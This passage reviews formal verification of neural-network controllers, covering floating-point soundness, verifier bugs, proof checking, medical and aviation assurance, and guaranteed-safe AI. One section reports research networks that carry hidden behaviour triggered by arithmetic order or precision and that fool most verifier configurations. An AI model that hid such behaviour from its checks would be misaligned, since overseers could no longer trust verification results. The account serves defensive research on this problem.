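In the docking task, which has four state variables, ReachECO proved three controllers safe until docking, in 15 to 65 minutes. No tool in the 2025 or 2026 reachability competition had proved the task for its full starting set, and ReachECO covered a larger set. However, Kresse and colleagues trained new controllers that are easier to analyse, so their result does not settle the competition's problem. One of the three controllers needed no changes and another needed five. The third needed changes in 3,309 of roughly 690 million cells, and its patch was almost as large as the original circuit.

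In the last task, a car moving in two dimensions has to steer around two obstacles. Its state is its two position coordinates, heading and speed. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but its computed sets touched the unsafe set at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The whole repair took 42 seconds.

It is unclear whether those cells were dangerous. The 1,000 safe runs show with 95% confidence only that failures occur in at most about 0.3% of runs drawn the same way. Sampled runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions, so a rare failure there could have gone unseen. But the proof could also have failed because the analysis overestimates where the car can go. The analysis lets the car move in any direction during each short time segment, which adds about 10 cm around its position in the first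 check and about 1 cm in the refined one. This probably explains little of the problem. The upright boxes that carry the analysis from one step to the next are a likelier source of error, because they don't record how the car's heading and position are related.

An engineer could settle whether the original controller was unsafe by finding a real run in which it hits an obstacle, or by proving it safe with tighter sets. The proof for the repaired car holds in either case. If no run can reach a changed cell, the change has no effect. If runs can reach it and the old action was safe, the repair may have reduced performance without improving safety.

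### Limits of the method

None of the three tasks has more than four state variables. Dividing six variables as finely as in the docking task would give about 18 trillion cells, although ReachECO examines only the cells that its computed sets reach. Long searches also take a lot of computation unless the engineer already knows part of the losing set or which actions to try.

The method does not apply directly to an ordinary neural network, whose output varies continuously with the state, so an engineer would first have to train a controller that uses cells. The reachability calculations are also written separately for each task, so a new plant needs its own sound bounds on the motion between decisions. The current bounds are coarse. Tighter ones could avoid some unnecessary repairs, but a graphics processor would have to compute them fast enough to repeat the calculation after every change.

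## Checking the proof itself

The tools that prove or repair a controller are programs too, and they can be wrong. Anyone who relies on the word "verified" also relies on a chain of files, programs and machines called the trusted base. An error in any part of it can make the claim false:

| Part of the trusted base | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Encoding of the specification and plant | A speed in km/h enters a formula that uses m/s |
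| Exported network file | The file leaves out a branch of the controller's program |
| Solver's code | A bug skips a case that contains a violation |
| Solver's arithmetic | Rounding makes an upper bound slightly too low |
| Software that runs the controller | It works at a different numerical precision from the verifier |
| Hardware that runs the controller | A graphics processor adds numbers in an unexpected order |

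A better solver cannot correct the encoding, so a person still has to review it.

### The network that the verifier reads

An exporter usually converts a trained network to ONNX, a common file format, and the verifier proves a property of the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX lacks a formal semantics, which would define mathematically the function each file represents. Its documentation explains convolution, a standard operation on images, in one sentence, and refers readers to other software libraries for details of some operations. VNN-LIB, the language the verification competition uses to state properties, also lacks a formal semantics. Without these definitions, nobody can prove that a verifier reads the files correctly.

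Exporters can also lose part of a controller. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that some exporters run a program once and record only the operations it performs. Suppose a car's controller uses a network at most distances but brakes fully when the gap is below 5 m. If the exporter runs it at 20 m, the file contains no emergency braking, and a proof about the file concerns a different controller. Running the original and exported controllers on the same inputs reveals a missing branch only if at least one input reaches it.

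### Why the order of addition matters

Most network verifiers treat the network as a function over real numbers. Computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The computer therefore has to round 16,777,217, and the standard rule gives 16,777,216. Working from left to right,

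16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0,

but subtracting first gives

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1.

Every neuron adds up weighted inputs. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. If a controller brakes when the sum above exceeds ½, a proof over the real numbers shows that it brakes, but on a computer that adds from left to right, the rounded sum is too small and the car coasts.

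Carefully built verifiers guard against errors in their own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. Working from left to right in single precision, outward rounding gives the range from 0 to 2, which contains both results. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that another computer produces. A verifier that uses double precision, with 53 binary digits, gets exactly 1 in either order.

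*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. The paper proves that interval arithmetic and its common refinements can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the verifier still analyses the real-valued network.

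### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Szász and colleagues also tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They made five altered versions, each with a few extra neurons that respond to the way the computer does its arithmetic. Two respond to numerical precision and three to the order of addition. An altered network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly under normal conditions and 0.11% when its hidden behaviour is active.

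The three order-sensitive networks were run in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two were used), processor (ordinary or graphics) and batch size (one or ten images). The first network's hidden behaviour appeared in five environments, the second's in one and the third's in none. With one of the libraries on a graphics processor, changing only the batch size switched the first network's behaviour.

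They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. The verifiers included MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, and β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. A practically sound verifier would certify none of the images.

| Altered network | Configurations misled, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision | 10 |
| Sensitive to order, easiest for verifiers | 0 |
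| Sensitive to order, harder | 6 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder network to luck, since their theorems show that these methods offer no guarantee.

The experiment shows that a malicious supplier could hide behaviour from a verifier, but it does not measure how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. The hardest network also never misbehaved in the environments tested. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still account for it, because it is very difficult to list every order of operations a complex system might use. If the deployed system always uses one known order, a verifier can be practically sound by using the same order, precision and rounding rules.

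### How much rounding affects ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a certifier whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier computes in exact fractions and certifies an image if the network's top score exceeds every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the largest change allowed in the image and L limits how fast the difference between two scores can change.

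For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray also searched at the standard values, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. Murray then changed the networks' parameters to magnify rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. In the digit classifier, the change magnified these errors about a million times. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

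Rounding therefore seems unlikely to matter for a normally trained network whose proof has a comfortable margin. It matters more if the margin is very small or the network comes from an untrusted source. These experiments used image classifiers, however, and a controller's errors can also build up over time.

### Verifying the code that runs

Another approach is to verify the controller's code instead of a mathematical description of it. Software verifiers already do this for programs written in C, a language common in embedded systems, and many of them model floating-point arithmetic exactly.

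Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that rounding can change whether a proof holds. Some networks use the function x/(|x| + 1) in place of sigmoid (S-shaped) functions because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows. In single precision, however, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program.

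Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. With 15 minutes per program, the average verifier gave a correct answer on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, got 162 right and none wrong. Of the 225 wrong answers across all eight tools, 215 were false alarms. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo.

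The results on control tasks were worse. The benchmark includes 296 programs based on controllers for balancing a pole, flying in formation and docking a spacecraft. These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the programs, and the other seven tools solved none. Many engineers will therefore have to verify an idealised network and account for rounding separately.

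Standard mathematical functions cause further trouble because the exact result of a function such as the exponential depends on the software library. Giving the verifiers the source code of one library, MUSL, removed almost all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on programs that call these functions. But ESBMC then solved fewer programs, and most answers from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

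### Bugs in verifiers

Established verifiers have also had bugs. *SoundnessBench (2024)*, the benchmark of hidden violations that the 2025 competition adopted, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Its networks are fairly small. The paper recommends retraining them as search methods improve, because a violation that every tool can find no longer tests soundness.

Bugs in a verifier can go unnoticed for a long time. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC on their benchmark and found that wrong answers jumped in the 2022 and 2023 versions. They traced the jump to an error in one algorithm, which nobody had noticed until they released an earlier version of the benchmark. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero, but the 2025 version gave ten.

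Rounding inside a solver can also produce an invalid proof. Szász and colleagues included an older test network that exploits such errors, and three verifiers that rely on numerical optimisation gave wrong results on it. In the LLM2Cert study, a stricter recheck rejected four certificates from floating-point optimisation.

### Adding rounding to the proof

Instead of predicting the order of addition, a verifier can bound the error for every order. In single precision, each addition has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, provided the result is not too large for the format. The error in a sum of n numbers is then at most

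((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (sum of their absolute values).

For the three numbers in the earlier example, this limit is about 4, and the actual error is 0 or 1 depending on the order. The limit is loose but valid for both computers.

Murray carries bounds like this through all the layers of a network. The certifier then requires

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is the computed lead of the top score over another score. E₁ limits the rounding error in that lead at the original image, and E₂ limits it at every image within ε. Both are needed because L applies only to the real-valued network. The argument has to go from the computed lead to the real one at the first image, and back again at the second.

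The extra terms reduce the number of inputs the method can certify. The results in the last column below use a double-precision run of the network to measure some of the rounding error before deployment.

| Task | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, worst-case rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
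| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle-physics data (HIGGS) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

The drawback is greatest for the photographs, whose inputs are large compared with ε. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certifies nothing. The method also does not cover smooth functions such as tanh, whose computed values contain rounding errors of their own.

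Outward rounding can also greatly reduce how much a verifier can certify. Murray found that the single-precision mode of GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers.

For a controller, an engineer can treat the rounding error as a small error in the action. The car in a crosswind stays on the road if its network satisfies |c + 2s − r| < 1.25. If rounding changes c by at most 0.001, proving the inequality with 1.249 in place of 1.25 also covers the deployed network.

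Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large for the format. The engineer still has to bound the error from converting the weights and rounding the products.

### Proof logs and independent checkers

A verifier's "unsat" answer normally comes with nothing that can be rerun to check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production (2022)* addresses this by having the verifier record the steps of its proof in a log that a much smaller program can check.

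For the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.5 with x between −1 and 1, the log would contain the split at x = 0 and, for each case, the numbers to multiply the inequalities by so that they add up to a contradiction. When x ≥ 0, for instance, a violation requires x > 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the log starts from the original query, then goes through each split and confirms that every new bound follows from a permitted rule. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits, so errors in the search cannot make a false proof pass.

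Proof logs can be very large. If every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification (2025)* describes how to shrink logs from the verifier Marabou by tracing which intermediate results each step depends on. Rounding errors can also make a log invalid even when the "unsat" answer is right, so a rejected log does not show that the controller is unsafe.

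Relying on a checked proof means trusting the checker. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs and rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra (2024)* replaces it with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves the core of that checker sound. The argument that Marabou's logs convert correctly to the new format is only on paper. A conversion error should make the checker reject a valid proof rather than accept a false one, because the checker tests the converted numbers.

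### TorchLean

Proof assistants can cover more of the chain. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. George and colleagues built TorchLean so that engineers can train, run and verify a network from a single definition in Lean. Engineers can interpret that definition over real numbers, over ranges, or in a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. The team proved that, for basic arithmetic, the single-precision model agrees with a standard theory of rounding as long as no result overflows or is undefined.

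TorchLean can also import bounds from faster tools such as α,β-CROWN and check them against its own definition of the network. If the check is sound, an error in the external tool cannot cause TorchLean to accept a false bound.

The approach is still slow and limited. On 30 digit-recognition problems, TorchLean's own methods proved at most six, while an external program found bounds that would prove 13. Those bounds count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked them. The test used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose operations Lean's kernel cannot check, so even the six proofs depend on the computer's arithmetic being correct.

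George and colleagues also tried a controller with a neural Lyapunov function. A small search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's single-precision model, roughly 80,000 times as long. They report an upper bound of 0.1869 on the training loss over a small region. Positive values of this loss appear to indicate violations, so a positive bound does not prove the controller stable.

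### What a kernel-checked proof leaves unproved

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to check that the theorem states what they intended and that the axioms are true. Murray used AI tools to help write the proofs in Rocq, another proof assistant, then personally reviewed the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. Whether an axiom is true can also depend on a large piece of unverified software, as in the vancomycin study, where the axiom stands for the network verifier's answer.

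A proof about a method may not cover the program that implements it. Murray's theory is machine-checked, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier's code but assumed that the network runs in real arithmetic.

Kernel-checked proofs usually do not cover the compiler, GPU code or hardware. George and colleagues keep their GPU code outside the proof and treat its agreement with the Lean definition as an assumption to test. The kernel also cannot check that the plant equations match the machine, or that the engineer installed the network the theorem describes.

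### What should accompany a claim of verification

- **Specification and plant model:** the full statement in physical units, with all ranges and assumptions, and an example state that satisfies its premises.
- **Network file:** the exact file that the verifier read, with a digital fingerprint that identifies it and a record linking it to the installed controller.
- **Export test:** a comparison of the original, exported and deployed versions on the same inputs, covering every branch of the surrounding code.
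- **Verifier:** its name, version and settings, whether its method is sound, and its results on problems with known violations.
- **Arithmetic:** the number format and rounding rules on the deployed machine, with an error bound that the proof includes. If the proof assumes a fixed order of operations, the claim should give evidence that the machine follows it.
- **Independent check:** a proof log and the checker that accepted it. If no log exists, agreement from a second verifier is useful but weaker evidence, because both may share a bug.
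- **Formal theorem:** for a proof-assistant result, the complete theorem statement and a list of all axioms, including any results from other tools.
- **Unproved parts:** the software, hardware and sensors that the proof assumes to work correctly, with the test results that support each assumption.

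## What can be claimed for a safety-critical system

A theorem about a controller holds only under certain conditions, even if its proof has been carefully checked. Whoever decides whether a machine may carry passengers or treat patients also needs evidence that those conditions hold for that machine. Engineers present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

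Take the braking car that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Suppose its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.4 m, so it brakes at any reading below v²/10 + 0.1v + 0.4 metres. Ignoring errors in the measured speed, the argument looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the conditions below hold, the car never hits the vehicle ahead | Proof |
| Full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s every second | Brake tests, including worn pads and wet roads |
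| The distance reading is never off by more than 0.4 m | Comparison with a more accurate instrument |
| The controller gets a new reading at least every 0.1 seconds | Timing analysis of the software |
| The lead vehicle holds its speed | None, because drivers do brake |

The argument fails for ordinary traffic because the last row assumes that the lead vehicle does not brake. No test can support a false assumption, so the engineer has to prove a different theorem, with larger gaps between vehicles, that allows the lead vehicle to brake.

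Suppose the engineer has done that, and the remaining conditions sometimes fail. If the brakes are too weak on one trip in 10,000 and the sensor error is too large on one trip in 1,000, the probability of a collision is at most

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 per trip.

The sum of the probabilities that the proof's conditions fail is an upper limit on the probability of a crash, since a failed condition does not always cause one. The proof adds nothing to this sum, so a better proof can't reduce it, but halving the sensor failures reduces it to 0.0006. The probabilities come from data, so the rare-failure calculation applies to them. Supporting the original sensor figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trips without an excessive sensor error.

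A monitor can also check some conditions while the car drives. If the controller commands braking at 5 m/s² and the car achieves only 4.9, the controller can brake earlier from then on. A monitor is useful only if it leaves time for a safe response. When the lead vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 16.7 m to eliminate a closing speed of 10 m/s, so detecting the lead vehicle's braking at a gap of 12 m is too late.

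Farrell and colleagues summarise a project that combined these kinds of evidence for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The engineers used GSN to break down the mission's objective. They verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that label the vehicle's sonar images, and used simulation to validate the model. Ocean currents are hard to predict, so they also developed ways to recompute reachable sets during the mission as information about the environment changes.

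### Vancomycert: the proof

The vancomycin study shows that a complete proof can leave much of the safety argument still to be made. Too little of this antibiotic may fail to cure an infection, and Sirman and colleagues cite a report that it damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients. Their network sets a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

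**Patient model.** The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. A dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates it, and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. With kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, for example, the concentration peaks after 2.6 hours at 0.77·D/V. When the next dose is due, 0.33·D/V remains.

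**Specification.** The total concentration must never exceed a limit, C_safe.

**Network check.** If the present concentration is c, the network's dose must satisfy

c + (peak rise from the dose) ≤ C_safe.

This condition defines which actions are safe, as a control envelope does. If the limit is 20 mg/L, c is 10 mg/L and V is 50 litres, then with the rates above the largest permitted dose is about 646 mg.

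The time of the peak does not depend on the size of the dose, so for a given patient the peak rise is a constant times the dose. The condition is therefore linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it. The constant contains exponentials that Marabou cannot represent exactly, so the specification uses upper and lower bounds on them, which the proof assistant Rocq has to verify. Which bounds to use depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. The paper's explanation swaps the two cases, but the specification file has them correct.

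**Proof for unlimited time.** The Rocq proof works by induction on the number of doses:

1. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit so far and is c when the next dose is due.
2. Every earlier dose is past its peak, because the interval between doses is at least the time to peak. The drug already in the blood can therefore only decline from c.
3. The new dose adds at most its peak rise, and the network check shows that c plus this rise is within the limit.
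4. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies again.

Vehicle produces both the Marabou queries and the Rocq statement from one file. Sirman and colleagues suggest that future versions could avoid taking Marabou's answer as an axiom by following SMTCoq, which replays a solver's proof inside the proof assistant with a verified checker.

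The link also required a workaround because Marabou cannot search for violations of the form "greater than". The property therefore has to use < instead of ≤. At the limit itself, the only safe dose is zero, but the exported network always outputs a slightly positive number. So the specification requires a dose below a tiny value ε whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and the study counts such a dose as zero. The theorem applies exactly only if the device that delivers the drug also treats such a dose as zero.

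### What the theorem leaves out

The published theorem does not bound the full drug concentration for a patient who already has some of the drug in their blood. The network's first dose depends on this amount, but the formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses that the network gives. The gap looks easy to close if the earlier drug is past its peak. Its contribution then only declines, so the induction still works once the formula includes it and the network reads the full total.

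In Sirman and colleagues' model, elimination is proportional to concentration, so adding up the doses is exact. They describe it as an over-approximation, on the grounds that the body clears the drug faster at higher concentrations, but proportional elimination already accounts for this. The proof therefore has no hidden safety margin to cover errors in the model or the measurements.

Errors in the reading or the model can make the check permit an unsafe dose. If a patient's true concentration is 10 mg/L but the reading is 9 mg/L, a check with a limit of 20 mg/L permits a dose that adds 11 mg/L, which takes the patient to 21 mg/L. If the kidneys start to eliminate the drug half as fast as the model assumes, a first dose that should peak at 20 mg/L peaks at about 22 mg/L. The drug can itself damage the kidneys, so a dangerous concentration may make the model's assumption less accurate.

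An engineer could allow for both errors by proving a stricter condition, such as

c + 1 + 1.11 × (peak rise) ≤ 20.

However, this would lower the permitted doses, and the specification does not require the treatment to work. A network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network to imitate simple dosing rules on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats an infection. They intended it only to show that the method works.

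A hospital would need evidence on at least these points:

| Assumption or requirement | What could go wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes how the drug enters the blood | The model is for oral doses, but doctors usually give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs little of it | A model of infusion, compared with patient data |
| kₐ, kₑ and V are correct and constant | Kidney function changes during treatment | Repeated blood tests, with a new network check when the estimates change |
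| The network receives the true concentration | Laboratory error or delay | A measured error bound, included in the proof |
| The patient stays within the checked ranges | The range for white blood cells starts at 7.5 thousand per microlitre, and many healthy people have fewer | A wider check, or a rule that returns control to a doctor |
| The patient receives the dose that the network chose | Pump faults, missed doses or drugs from another source | Device tests and monitoring |
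| The treatment works | The doses are too small | A second specification and clinical trials |

The fourth row means that a patient's improvement could take them outside the range covered by the proof. The second row means that a hospital would have to run Marabou for each patient. The Rocq proof holds for any patient's constants, but Marabou checks the network for one set at a time.

The study therefore supports only the claim that the drug concentration stays within the limit forever if the patient starts without the drug, has a body that follows the model with the stated constants, and stays within the checked ranges, and if the readings are exact and the doses are delivered correctly. A doctor could use this claim only with evidence that its conditions hold for the actual patient.

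### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation standards grade software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A for catastrophic to level E for no effect, and the grade determines how much evidence the software needs. The standards also accept formal proof for conventional software, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how proof can replace some tests.

Certification requirements fit learned components less well. One standard requirement is that tests exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can meet this requirement for a neural network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. Meeting it is therefore almost no evidence that the tests are adequate.

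The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Their project, ForMuLA, reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence of a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. The estimator supports maintenance on the ground and controls nothing, so the project did not test closed-loop proofs. One of the three test cases in a follow-up project, MLEAP, was closer to control: drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*.

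EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) gives formal methods two roles, the first of which is to show robustness in adverse conditions. The paper calls them promising for this, but limited so far to "local evaluations". That caution is more warranted for networks that process camera images than for small controllers, since verifiers can now prove or disprove properties of the ACAS Xu networks over wide ranges of inputs.

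The second role is to show that a network keeps its properties when engineers convert it to run on an aircraft's hardware. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. Rounding and the order of addition cause problems at this step. EASA also asks applicants to analyse differences between mathematical libraries, and says that graphics processors will need their own guidance.

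The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal for them, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will come later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Consultation on the draft closed in August.

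In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If regulators treated network verifiers the same way, engineers might be able to check a verifier's proof log with a small trusted checker instead of qualifying the whole verifier.

### The industry standard

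The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, which will be the main technical standard for machine learning in aircraft. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the standard's seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and only components up to level C, which excludes the two most critical levels. The first issue also excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as the cruise controller of Teuber and colleagues, even when they come with a proof. A second issue of the standard is to cover reinforcement learning, and the working group plans a separate report by June 2027 on what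 the standard lacks for it.

The slides do not mention formal methods, so it is unclear how much a proof will count under the standard. They equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error, which fits statistical tests better than a claim about every state. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process rather than the resulting system. A proof is evidence about the resulting system, so this concern could strengthen the case for counting proofs.

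### No approved controller so far

The FAA has gone further with individual cases, agreeing with Collins on how to show that a neural network called Recommended Cruise Level meets the regulations. The network suggests an efficient altitude and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so it needs only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe it as a first case chosen for its low risk. As evidence, they list the network's design, training data and test results, but no formal proof.

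That network is an adviser rather than a controller. None of these regulatory accounts names a learned controller that an aviation authority has approved or that is in service on a civil aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to approve its first machine-learning systems by the end of 2025, but did not say what those systems do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also describes moving beyond decision support as a future step. For now, learned controllers have formal safety proofs only in research studies.

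### Extending the idea to advanced AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a cruise controller. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry gave an early outline in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2016. They identify five problems: modelling the environment, writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building engines that scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Where a component such as a vision network has no specification of its own, they propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system, such as the distance a car keeps from obstacles.

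*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, applies this approach to advanced AI. It requires a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. These correspond to the plant model, specification and proof engine used for controllers.

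The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea. Under the plan ARIA published in 2024, a powerful AI would help people model a specific task, such as balancing an electricity grid. The AI would then propose a controller and a proof, and a checker simple enough to trust would accept or reject them.

Critics object that nobody has an adequate model of the world. No equations describe how people or markets respond to an AI's actions, and even Vancomycert, which modelled a single drug, required many assumptions about one patient. Supporters reply that the model can include uncertainty, as long as real behaviour is among the possibilities it allows, and that monitors can switch to a backup when observations contradict the model. This is a good answer for a grid or a drug pump. For a general-purpose assistant, a model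 broad enough to include everything people might do would probably leave few useful actions that anyone could prove safe.

Another objection is that no formula defines harm. Supporters answer that a specification can limit particular quantities, such as voltage or drug concentration, without defining harm in general. But such limits cover only the harms that someone thought to include and knew how to measure. Deception, for example, has no agreed measurement.

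The third objection is scale, since current closed-loop proofs cover plants with few variables and networks much smaller than a language model. The reply is to verify what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. LLM2Cert already does this on a small scale, verifying controllers written by a language model without proving anything about the model. But it often failed on harder systems with five to ten variables, and an electricity grid has thousands of variables.
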